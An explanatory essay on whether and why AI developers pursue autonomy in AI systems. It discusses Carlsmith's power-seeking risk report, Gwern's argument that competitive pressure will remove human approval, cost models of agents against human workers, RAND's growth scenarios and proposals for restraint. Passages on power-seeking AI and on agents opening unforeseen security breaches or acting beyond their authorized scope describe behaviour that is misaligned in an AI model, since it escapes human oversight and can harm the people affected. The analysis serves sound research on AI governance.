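# Whether and why developers deliberately pursue autonomy in AI systems

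## What autonomy means and what counts as aiming for it

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without a person's involvement. A chatbot that answers one question and then waits for the next has very little. A program that takes a bug report in the evening and has the application repaired by morning has much more, as does a driverless taxi. Roboticists have worked on unattended machines for decades. Since 2023, large technology firms have also stepped up their work on software that acts by itself, built on the same kind of model that runs a chatbot, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

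These firms may want independence itself, or they may want something else, such as cheap work or high test scores, and get independence as a side effect, whether or not they expected it. These cases are hard to tell apart, partly because "autonomous" has two quite different meanings and partly because people often say "capable" or "agentic" when they mean "autonomous".

### Autonomy, capability and agency

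In robotics, autonomy usually means the ability to work for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from that usage and defines autonomy as how far a developer has "designed" an agent to work without its "user" taking part. This definition suits the paper's purpose of helping developers choose a level of autonomy, but it has two problems when the question is whether developers pursue autonomy deliberately. First, autonomy that arose by accident would not count. Second, the paper's "user" is whoever issued the request, which may be another AI system, so an agent that checks each step with a second AI system would have low autonomy even if no person ever looked at either of them. Dropping the design clause and counting only people makes the definition neutral about where autonomy comes from.

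Capability is how well a system performs its tasks, which developers usually measure with benchmarks, or standard sets of scored problems. Agency is what a system is able to do. Feng and colleagues describe it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, using "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. In practice, agency depends heavily on which tools the developer connects. They use two agents to illustrate how agency differs from autonomy. The first can only call a calculator, so it has low agency, but it has high autonomy because it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised. The second has more agency because it has many tools, but less autonomy because it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

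Capability is also distinct from autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil propose two scales for AI agents, one for what an agent can do and one for what it may do. They compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a job but still need approval before starting. On the permission scale, the human role ranges from "hands on", where a person triggers every task, to "mind off", where people write the policies and the agent runs the operation within them. They tried the scheme on a data-engineering agent already in use at the company and set its permission level below what its abilities would have supported.

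Zheng and colleagues limit this separation by treating capability as a ceiling on permission, which seems right. An agent that gets each step right nine times in ten, and cannot repair its own mistakes, will complete fifty steps in a row about once in two hundred attempts, so nobody would leave it alone for that long. Rising capability makes more autonomy feasible, but someone still has to remove the approval prompt, and that need not be the developer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its Claude models, treats autonomy as the joint result of the model's behaviour, the user's style of oversight and the product's design. Feng and colleagues make a good case that developers can choose a level of autonomy separately from capability. Whether developers do so, and whether they choose more autonomy or less, is a separate question.

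Some writers define autonomy differently. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves "autonomous" for an agent over which no principal (the person or organization it acts for) retains authority. A coding agent that works alone all weekend would not qualify if its owner could revoke its permissions. An older usage, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, ties autonomy to learning. A system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that standard, a factory robot that repeats one programmed movement for a month in an empty building has little or no autonomy, though a roboticist would say it has a lot. Neither usage is wrong, but because the definitions differ, a firm could truthfully deny that it builds autonomous systems,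 meaning systems over which no principal retains authority, while selling systems that run unattended for days.

### Self-set goals

The stronger, philosophical meaning of autonomy concerns where a system's goals come from. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, contrasts it with a milder kind of self-government, in which people cede control over some domain, such as driving or managing money, to a machine. In Wheeler's view, a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it based on experience. This can be called having "self-set goals", where the goals are final ones, which a system pursues for their own sake and not as a means to another.

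A self-driving taxi shows that a system can have the milder kind of autonomy without the stronger. A passenger enters an address, and the software picks the route, changes lanes and brakes for cyclists, while no person steers or sits ready to take over. If it can do all this within a certain area and in certain weather, it is at Level 4 on the car engineers' scale of 0 to 5, which, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize it, means that no driver needs to intervene under those conditions. That is a high degree of autonomy, but the passenger chose the destination, and legislators and developers set the requirement to get there legally and without hitting anyone. The software sets itself many intermediate goals, such as reaching the left lane before the junction, but they all serve ends that other people gave it.

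The J3016 standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, has discouraged the word "autonomous" from the start because it suggests a kind of self-governance, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022).

Learning from experience does not turn one kind of autonomy into the other. Wheeler considers the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account, in which a machine is more autonomous the more its own history shapes its behaviour, the more that behaviour emerges from within rather than from an external design, and the more the machine can reflect on its own workings and change them. He finds the account useful but incomplete, because it does not fully capture the requirement that an agent have a life-plan of its own. A company that sets out to build a driverless taxi is therefore deliberately pursuing autonomy, but this is not evidence that it wants the taxi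 to have its own life-plan.

### Agents, tools and loops

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment, for example by running code or sending messages. The word has no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent complain in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and existing definitions differ on whether an agent must act independently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while the definition in Anthropic's usage study requires only that a system have tools with which it can act. A tool AI, by contrast, gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions by itself. The first is a tool AI and the second is an agent.

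Agentic planning is choosing actions by using a model of the world to predict which of them will achieve an objective. The term comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on how AI systems might come to disempower humanity. He counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and various self-driving cars as agentic planners. A thermostat is not one, and neither is a language model that merely writes out a business plan on request, since it does not produce the text to achieve an objective. Agentic planning does not require autonomy, since a planner can wait for a person to confirm every move. Carlsmith also allows that a system that only answers questions might plan while working out its answers.

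Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Developers specify the reward but usually not the behaviour, so what earns the reward can surprise them.

A system has a person "in the loop" if it cannot act until that person approves the action, and a person "on the loop" if it acts while the person watches and can intervene. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, move from the first arrangement toward the second as they gain experience. New users are more likely to approve actions one at a time, while experienced users more often let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

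### Three routes, and a flammable table

Carlsmith gives three kinds of reason why people might build AI systems that plan agentically and understand their strategic situation. Such systems may be useful. Building them may be the only way, or the most efficient way, to get something else people want. Or these properties may emerge in sufficiently sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wants them. His scheme needs a little adjustment to fit autonomy, because he is writing about planning and strategic awareness rather than operation without a user.

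In the most straightforward case, developers pursue autonomy because it makes a system useful. A customer buys an agent so she can do something else while it works, and the developer therefore builds it to run alone. Both want autonomy only as a means, but they still pursue it deliberately, since people choose means on purpose.

Available techniques can also lead developers to autonomy less directly. Suppose a developer wants software that can handle a wide range of office work. Automating the tasks one by one is slow, and most of them have little training data. Carlsmith suggests that it could be cheaper to first train a general planner, perhaps by reinforcement learning in an environment with many agents, and then adjust it for particular jobs. A developer who does this ends up with a system that can decide for itself what to do next, because building one was the cheaper way to automate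 the office work.

The remaining route is by-product autonomy, unintended independent behaviour that results from training for something else. Developers might train a model on a task that hardly resembles acting, such as predicting text, and the model might begin to make and execute plans internally. Carlsmith adds that the developers might not be able to tell.

Carlsmith explains what he means by "incentives" with an imagined market for tables. People pay well for tables, and the only available wood, or the cheapest, is flammable. He says there are then incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for tables that resist fire. In this sense, there can be strong incentives to produce something no one wants. So the claim that "there are strong incentives to build autonomous AI" may well be true, but it doesn't show whether anybody wants the autonomy.

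The comparison also suggests a test. If the carpenter switches to fire-resistant wood when it is offered at the same price, he was never after flammability. Likewise, a developer who wanted only the finished work should be content with a system that was just as good and just as cheap but needed a person's approval at every step. But a person's time costs money, so for a lot of commercial work no such system could be as cheap, and there the wish for cheap work and the wish for autonomy are hard to distinguish even in principle. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and says that he would take substantial comfort from learning that planning systems were not uniquely useful.

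Foreseeing a result is not the same as intending it. A carpenter knows that his wood can burn, but he doesn't intend it to. Carlsmith admits in a footnote that he has no principled way to draw the line. AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move, yet they intended it to play well, so at some higher level they intended the good moves too. If a designer thinks a system is likely to seek power in ways the designer does not want, and deploys it anyway, Carlsmith tentatively classes the result as "unintended". Whether autonomous behaviour counts as intended depends a lot on how it is described. A developer can intend an agent to work through the night without intending a particular thing it does during that time, especially if that falls outside its authorized scope, meaning the actions and targets that the people responsible have permitted.

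### What would count as evidence

A system could come to run unattended by any of these routes, so running unattended doesn't show which one led there. The evidence for that has to come from what developers say and do.

The most direct evidence that a company is aiming for autonomy is an announcement that it wants systems that work without people. Such statements are also the easiest evidence to produce. The industry uses the word "agent" so loosely that a promise of agents might mean a chatbot with a search tool.

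Design settings are harder to fake, because somebody had to decide whether the product asks before each action and whether the user can turn that off. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores an agent by inspecting its orchestration code, the software that runs the model as part of a working application, for how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it is under. If that code has no approval step, the developers probably meant the agent to act without one, though they may just not have had time to add it.

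Training targets show what developers were aiming for at an earlier stage. If developers use reinforcement learning to reward finished tasks and penalize each question to the user, they are training for autonomy, whatever they call it. The case is less clear if they reward finished tasks but provide no one to answer questions during training. The system may well learn not to ask, which the developers may or may not have intended.

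Feng and colleagues observe that the usual benchmarks score agents on completing tasks without help, and they suspect that this is partly why research keeps heading towards automation. They propose assisted evaluation, in which a user is available to help and testers look for the least user involvement that still lets the agent reach a set success rate. A laboratory that publishes only unaided scores gives its engineers no credit for building an agent that asks for help when it needs it. But assisted evaluation can take five rounds of testing instead of one, so laboratories might prefer unaided tests because they are easier to run, with greater autonomy as a side effect rather than the aim.

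Effort to prevent or limit independent behaviour is evidence against aiming for autonomy. By default, Claude Code requires its user to approve each action, and Anthropic says it trains its models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. ExxonMobil's engineers restricted their data agent more than they needed to. These measures make the systems slower and less convenient, and a developer who wanted as much autonomy as possible would not adopt them.

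Still, safeguards are limited evidence of what a developer wants. Claude Code's developer also built an option that lets users approve everything automatically. Some limits are meant to make people comfortable handing over more. For example, Zheng and colleagues offer their permission scale as a way for organizations to move faster as well as more safely. Such restraint is good evidence that a developer does not want unlimited autonomy, but rather weak evidence that it wants none. Stronger evidence would be a developer giving up a sale or withdrawing a product because the system ran with too little supervision, since that is much more expensive than adding a confirmation box.

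## Why a system that acts can be worth more than one that advises

A developer loses little by withdrawing a product because it runs with too little supervision if customers would pay no more for it than for a system that gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, who seems to have introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011, pointed out that a program that acts and one that advises can both work out which action would score best on some measure, and differ only in whether they then act on the answer or display it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that even a very advanced AI could work this way, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer than one that acted.

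*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, usually known as Gwern, quotes Karnofsky at length to disagree with him. If Karnofsky is right, developers could turn most agents into tools by changing the last step, so that the system recommends an action instead of taking it. Anyone arguing that autonomy is useful then has to show that having the system take the action is worth a lot of money. Several versions of the argument instead support good planning, which a customer could have without giving up control.

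### Tasks that seem to need planning

Carlsmith's version concerns agentic planning combined with what he calls strategic awareness. A system is strategically aware if it plans with models good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people and the world. He thinks planning is a very general way to achieve a goal, and is especially valuable in complex, unfamiliar environments that allow little trial and error. A company, for example, can't launch the same product ten thousand times to find out which launch works best. He sees similar conditions in selling products, running experiments and pursuing political or military aims, and in many of their sub-tasks, such as allocating resources and communicating with stakeholders. Strategic awareness helps with all of these because it is close to a basic understanding of what is going on.

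The value of planning doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to let a system act alone. In Carlsmith's view, even a system that only answers questions would benefit from planning what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. A firm could also buy a system that plans very well and have its own staff carry out the plans.

He gives an 80% probability that there will be strong incentives to build systems with planning, strategic awareness and advanced capabilities, assuming it becomes possible and affordable to build them by 2070. "Advanced" here means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. As with the flammable tables, he counts available techniques and by-products as "incentives" too, but the 80% rests mostly on usefulness.

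The other 20% comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful, even for tasks that seem to call for them. Carlsmith's impression is that people have often been wrong when they predicted that a machine would need some ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars he had in view in 2021, for example, had little broad grasp of their situation, though one might have expected driving to require it. He was also unsure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, or language models writing code did any high-level planning. Translation and protein classification seem to work without such planning, and specialized systems may need less of it than general ones. The dangers of planning systems might also deter some buyers.

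Carlsmith expects systems without these properties to play a key part in the economy even in the 80% case. The 20% case is a world in which more or less all systems lack them.

A simpler argument is that customers have goals, so they will want machines that pursue those goals. But this shows only that the customer and the machine together should pursue the goal. A manager could tell an agent each morning what to do that day, and the agent could plan no further than that evening. It would have a fair amount of autonomy, since it would run unattended for hours, and it could be extremely useful, but the manager would still be responsible for any project that took a month. If the agent became much better than the manager at deciding what to do each day, the manager's instructions would make the results worse.

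Systems that search for whatever achieves a goal can also find methods that people would not have thought of. The standard example is AlphaGo's move 37 in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move illustrates why people want machines that plan, but it's a poor example of why they want machines that act, because a person placed AlphaGo's stones for it without making the move any worse.

### Gwern's claim that tools lose twice

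Gwern argues that having a person carry out or approve a machine's decisions limits how much faster the process can become. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times faster. In his example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so however fast the program becomes, it can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

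The person's share of the total time also grows as the software improves. Suppose an analysis takes nine minutes and approving it takes one. The approval is a tenth of the total, and nobody minds. If the analysis gets ninety times faster, it takes six seconds, and the approval accounts for about nine-tenths of the total. The person is no slower than before, but a buyer now has reason to ask whether the approval is worth having, or whether a somewhat worse program without it would be better.

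Gwern also argues that people working with an AI can stop adding anything to its performance. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs as assistants. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among several moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won by exploiting their human opponents' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

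Chess is an unusually favourable case for this argument because the rules fully define winning, and a human partner knows nothing more about the objective than the program has been given. By contrast, a lawyer who reads a drafted letter before it goes to a client may know that the client hates being hurried, which is information the software lacks. The lawyer's approval adds information about what people want, so it remains valuable even if the software is a much better writer. The chess history therefore supports removing the person where the objective is fully specified and results are easy to score, but it is weaker evidence for doing so in other work.

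Gwern puts more weight on his other claim, that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Algorithms learn and infer better when they can choose which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and what new data to collect. He compares this with medical and industrial trials. A sequential trial, in which researchers check the results as they come in, can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would require. A system that can only analyse the data people give it cannot make these savings.

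He adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent never does worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to take no action except communicating, in which case it behaves as a tool. It therefore does as well as the tool where actions don't help and better where they do. He says this holds provided the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

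The argument depends largely on those conditions. By the same reasoning, a car with a rocket engine is at least as good as a car without one, since the driver can always leave the rocket off. That is true if the rocket weighs nothing and no one ever lights it by mistake. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a customer has to choose between actual products that both make errors. When a tool makes a bad suggestion, someone may catch it before acting on it, whereas an agent will already have acted.

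The argument has a further problem if it is meant to support autonomy in particular, because many of the "actions" that Gwern lists happen inside the computation. His leading example is the attention mechanism, by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention makes a translation program a better tool, but the program can still do nothing until a person asks for a translation, and leave that person to decide how to use it.

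The argument is stronger for actions that reach outside the AI system. A coding agent learns a lot by running its code and reading the error messages, which it may do hundreds of times in a task. If a person had to approve each run, the agent would be close to useless, so here better results do require less human involvement. But a developer could let the agent read files and run tests freely while requiring approval to delete a database or send an email. Gwern's argument gives a good reason to stop requiring approval for reading files and running tests, but it doesn't show that doing the same for deletions and emails makes the system any more intelligent.

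### Engines, automobiles and hindsight

In *Why agents are powerful* (2022), Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a theory of agency meant to explain, among other things, why AI agents should be useful for important tasks. He also compares agents with automobiles to argue that Carlsmith's doubts may deserve less than 20% probability.

Kokotajlo thinks that when steam engines were new, a sensible person could have been more than 90% confident that self-propelled vehicles would be useful if anyone could build them, and that a sensible person in 1950 could have been as confident that computers would be useful in war. Carlsmith's reasons for doubt could have been raised about the vehicles too. Existing engines didn't move themselves, which might have been a clue to what sort of engine the economy needed, and for any particular route a conveyor belt might have done the job better. If Kokotajlo is right,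 doubts of this kind don't by themselves require anyone to stop at 80%.

The comparison also gives a reason why general agents might sell. A truck factory is expensive, but once there are roads, its trucks can carry almost anything almost anywhere, even if a special-purpose machine would do better on any single route. An agent might likewise be expensive to develop, but thousands of copies could then do thousands of different jobs, while building a separate tool for each job would cost more in total.

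The obvious answer is hindsight bias. Everyone now knows that cars and computers were enormously useful, which makes it very hard to judge what the evidence supported at the time. A proper judgment would require studying the alternatives as they looked then. For example, military computing could have stayed in a few central buildings that sent results to wherever people needed them, and a lot of computing did work that way for decades. Also, someone who gives a claim an 80% probability expects doubts of that strength to be mistaken four times in five, so a case in which they were mistaken is no evidence that 80% is too low.

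Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He says he aimed only to show that confidence above 90% can be reasonable despite such doubts, and the examples won't persuade people who don't share his intuition about them. He also disputes the poor record Carlsmith describes. Self-driving cars did turn out to need route-finding and image recognition, and board-game programs do benefit from searching possible moves. He suspects a selection effect, in which people come to care about a task once it looks easy to automate and so remember too many tasks that had shortcuts. But chess had a shortcut, and people treated it as a central test of intelligence long before any machine could play it well.

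He has another argument that doesn't depend on history. Some of the tasks people want to automate are agency tasks by definition. If the task is to gather data, build a model of the world from it, make a plan to achieve some result and carry the plan out, then whatever performs that task is an agent. This seems right, and it rules out the idea that a clever enough adviser could take over every job. But it doesn't establish that the agent has to be an AI system. A company whose staff use excellent tools can do all of these things too, and its staff can supply the agency that the definition requires.

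### An executive built from parts

Carlsmith considers how several AI systems, rather than one artificial executive, could automate the long-term planning of a company's chief executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings. Another generates plans for which the first predicts high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks for further systems. Together they work to make the company rich within the law, although no single system has that goal. Dividing the executive's work therefore does not remove the agentic planning. Carlsmith says explicitly that this planning is deliberate, since someone designed the combination for that purpose.

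The separation does provide places to put people. A panel of human judges could serve as the third system, or a manager could read each plan before the fourth system splits it up. Carlsmith says this would be a useful check, but he adds two cautions. If the person's part doesn't constrain what the whole system does, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine performs it. And as the other parts become faster and more sophisticated, the people hold the system back more, which puts pressure on the company to automate their parts too.

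The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the fullest case for this kind of design in 2019. His model, "comprehensive AI services", describes advanced AI as many systems that each provide a service. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum essay on whether advanced AI would seek power, takes the model to suggest that such AI need not be agentic by default, though it allows that there may be pressures toward agency. Carlsmith cites Drexler as disagreeing with him about how useful agents are and how far efficiency will displace people, and observes that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or have unbounded aims. Someone who accepts those arguments could still expect a market for bounded agents, such as one that books freight.

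Parts chosen separately should work less well than parts that developed together, according to the discussion of *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on splitting agents into components. An agent that plans how to find things out needs its picture of the situation, its goals and its means of acting to fit one another. In Carlsmith's example, the earnings predictor would ideally take into account which uncertainties matter to the plan under consideration, and the plan generator would take into account the predictor's weaknesses. The discussion cites bureaucracies as evidence, which is fair, but people also accept a lot of inefficiency in bureaucracies so that they can see who approved what.

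Firms could also divide work between tools and agents. A very capable system could advise a person on the few decisions with large consequences, while simpler agents carry out the routine actions that aren't worth a person's time. That would capture much of the saving in labour without giving the most capable systems any power to act. It works best when the important decisions arrive separately and in advance, and less well when they come up in the middle of a long task, as many do in programming.

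### When an agent is cheaper than a person

Whether it pays to let an agent finish a task alone depends on how often it fails, and long tasks offer more opportunities to fail. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves with every T hours of task length, where length means the time that a skilled person would need. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 2^(−t/T), and on average it needs 2^(t/T) attempts for each success. If an attempt costs k dollars per hour of task length, then

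cost per success = k · t · 2^(t/T).

Take k = $2, T = 2 hours, and a human who charges $100 an hour and always succeeds. For a two-hour task the agent needs two attempts on average at $4 each, so a success costs $8, against $200 for the human. For a twelve-hour task it needs 64 attempts at $24 each, which comes to $1,536, against $1,200. The costs are equal when 2^(t/T) = 50, or at about 5.6 times T, which is a little over eleven hours here. (T = 2 makes the arithmetic easy and isn't a measurement of any current system.)

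Making the agent more reliable moves this crossing point much further than making it cheaper. If T doubles from two hours to four, the crossing point also doubles, from 11.3 hours to about 22.6. If the price halves to $1 an hour instead, the same money buys twice as many attempts, which moves the crossing point by exactly T, to 13.3 hours.

The model leaves out the harm failures do and the cost of detecting them, and most work involves both. If a person has to check every attempt, and checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, each attempt costs $22 per hour of task length instead of $2, and the agent stops being worthwhile much sooner.

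| T, the length over which success halves | Longest task worth giving the agent if checking is free | Longest task if a person checks each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.3 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 22.6 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 16 hours | 90.3 hours | 35.0 hours |

When people check an agent's work, cheaper computing hardly helps. Even if the agent cost nothing, the 4.4 hours in the first row would rise only to 4.6. This favours using agents for work that software can check, such as code with good tests.

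The harm from failures matters at least as much. On a two-hour task with T = 2, the agent fails half the time. If the average failure causes more than $192 in damage, the human is cheaper. A bad draft of a report can be thrown away, but an agent that sends payments could easily lose more than $192 in one mistake.

Steady halving may, however, understate the agent's chance of success on longer tasks. People who get through the first hours of a project usually understand it better and become less likely to fail, and agents may do this to some extent. Suppose the chance of success is 2^(−(t/T)^0.7), which is still 50% at two hours but falls more slowly after that. The twelve-hour task then costs about $270 instead of $1,536, and the crossing point moves from 11.3 hours to almost 24.

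These comparisons are with an unaided human, but many customers are choosing between an agent and an adviser. If an advisory system lets a person do the job in a fifth of the time, a two-hour task costs $40 in wages, ignoring the system's running costs. The unchecked agent does it for $8 and stays cheaper for tasks of up to about 6.6 hours. But if someone has to check each of the agent's attempts, and each check also takes a fifth of the task's length, the agent costs $88 for the two-hour task and is more expensive than the adviser at every length. In this invented example, the agent's entire advantage over the adviser comes from nobody having to check its work.

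### RAND's two economies

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) applies the same comparison to a whole economy. Sytsma describes two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045, neither of them meant as a prediction. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and can multiply.

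The model is a standard growth model with AI added. Output Y in Agent World is

Y = K^α · [A · (L + ωN)]^(1−α),

where K is physical capital, A the level of technology, L the number of human workers, N the number of AI agents, and ω the number of human workers that one agent is worth. The exponent α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. Tool World has the same equation without the agents, so N is zero and labour can grow only as fast as the population. Technology improves through research, and ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World each human researcher has an AI assistant worth between 10% and 90% of another researcher. In Agent World, AI researchers simply add to the research workforce, and their number rises with investment in computing.

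Since nobody knows the right values for most of the AI quantities, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. One agent could be worth anything from one to ten workers, for example, and the economy could spend between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing. Growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, against 1.8% in a baseline without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

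The average of 3.6 overstates the typical run because a few explosive runs raise it greatly. The median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, compounded over twenty years, give an Agent World about 1.7 times as large, which would still be an enormous gain.

Sytsma acknowledges that much of the result follows from the model's assumptions. Tool World grows slowly because the model ties its growth to the human population, which is why Sytsma calls the result "unsurprising". Agents in the model are perfect substitutes for human workers, although studies of existing AI suggest that it complements them. Sytsma also assumes that developers have solved safety and control, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment, unrest or political resistance. The model includes no explicit limit on the number of agents from energy supply or hardware manufacturing.

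A more basic problem is that the two worlds differ in capability as well as autonomy. Tool World has narrow, specialized systems, while Agent World has general ones that match or exceed human abilities. The model has no scenario in which AI is as capable as the agents but needs a person's approval to act. Some of the 3.8-percentage-point gap in average growth rates therefore comes from much better AI, and the model can't show how much. The results also suggest that using agents for only part of the research workforce would bring little benefit. Growth hardly improved when agents made up less than a quarter of that workforce, and the very large gains came only when they made up 90% or more.

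Sytsma then estimates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's current GDP to make up for the lost growth. The figure depends on the planner's attitude to risk and counts only the years to 2045. If the difference in growth persists after that, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times. Sytsma calls the lower figure a modest threshold, given that people might put almost any value on preventing extinction. So even in a model that leaves out every danger of agents and gives them every economic advantage, a cautious society could still choose tools. A single firm making the same calculation would count its own share of the profits but very little of the risk to everyone else.

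### The case for leaving autonomy out

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, list those risks and argue firmly for restraint. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and they rank systems by how much control passes from people to the software. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model picks between branches of the program, chooses which functions to run and with what inputs, and decides at each step what to do and whether to continue. They call a system "fully autonomous" only at the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond predefined constraints.

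They collected statements about agents from product marketing, surveys, news reports and research, sorted them under fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how giving the system more control affects each value. They find that both benefits and risks rise for some values, including efficiency and assistance to the user, but that mainly risks rise for privacy, safety and security. Their most concrete argument is about security. At lower levels of autonomy, developers decide which code the system can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. Once the system can write and run its own code, it can open breaches that the developers did not foresee.

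One example of what a person in the loop can do comes from 1980, when computer systems falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Mitchell and colleagues argue persuasively that risk rises with autonomy, but their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their conclusion that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" is also hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which the help a system can give increases at every level. They favour semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, and hold that even artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it, should not be fully autonomous. Their definition of full autonomy does not depend on how long a system runs unattended. An agent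 could work alone for a week with a fixed set of functions and stay below their top level, while one that writes and runs a single unrestricted script under a programmer's supervision would reach it.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) treats agency as a property independent of intelligence and proposes measuring and controlling it directly. If that is feasible, a regulator could limit what a system may do on its own without limiting its intelligence. If Gwern is right that agency makes systems more intelligent, such a limit would also reduce performance. The size of the reduction would depend a lot on whether the limit covered actions like running tests or only actions like moving money.

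The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and takes no actions in it. One part would generate theories to explain data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached, so that the system reports uncertainty where the evidence supports several theories. They want a system that explains the world and can help with research, including research on AI safety, without being trained to please people or achieve goals.

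Gwern argues that neither kind of restraint will last. If agents are better than tools at both acting and thinking, people who use them will outcompete people who don't, and an industry agreement to sell only tools will be unstable. He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many copies failing at once could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the competitive pressure to remain. By this argument, a firm that keeps people in control, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would lose customers to one that doesn't, and a laboratory that builds only a Scientist AI would face rivals selling systems that run experiments as well as suggest them.

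The reply concerns what will happen, not what would be best, so both proposals could be right and still fail. It also holds only if agents still win after someone has paid for their mistakes, and the cost example shows that they don't always. A law that makes operators liable for the damage makes every failure more expensive for all competitors, which reduces the advantage of operating without a check. Liability works less well when the damage is too large for any firm to pay for.

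Even if customers preferred agents, a Scientist AI would still have one use. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could also serve as a guardrail for other developers' agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm so that dangerous actions can be blocked. Firms that sell agents might buy it for this purpose, because it would provide the cheap checking that, in the cost example, was necessary for long unattended tasks to be profitable. The Scientist AI, though designed to have no autonomy, could then make it affordable to give other systems more autonomy.

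## What developers say, measure and build into their products

OpenAI included autonomy in the definition of its goal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also says it will try to build AGI itself. By this definition, a system that did most jobs better than people but needed human approval for every step would not be AGI.

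OpenAI's charter states this aim plainly but doesn't explain why the systems have to be autonomous. OpenAI may have had in mind machines that do the work rather than help with it, since a machine that replaces a worker has to run without one. The definition doesn't include self-set goals, so a company could build such systems and still choose all of their goals.

A definition of AGI doesn't have to include autonomy. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI that ranks systems by performance and generality and, in Anthropic's summary, treats autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. A research paper doesn't commit the company to anything, so this is weak evidence of what Google DeepMind wants. But it suggests that OpenAI chose to include autonomy in its definition and didn't just adopt it along with the term.

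*Our principles*, a more recent statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeats the company's mission without defining AGI, and uses the word "autonomy" only for something the company wants to give its users. The German technology site heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), interpreted the statement as a shift in focus from the future to the present. OpenAI was still interested in autonomous systems, however, and a few months later it set out a much more specific plan for one.

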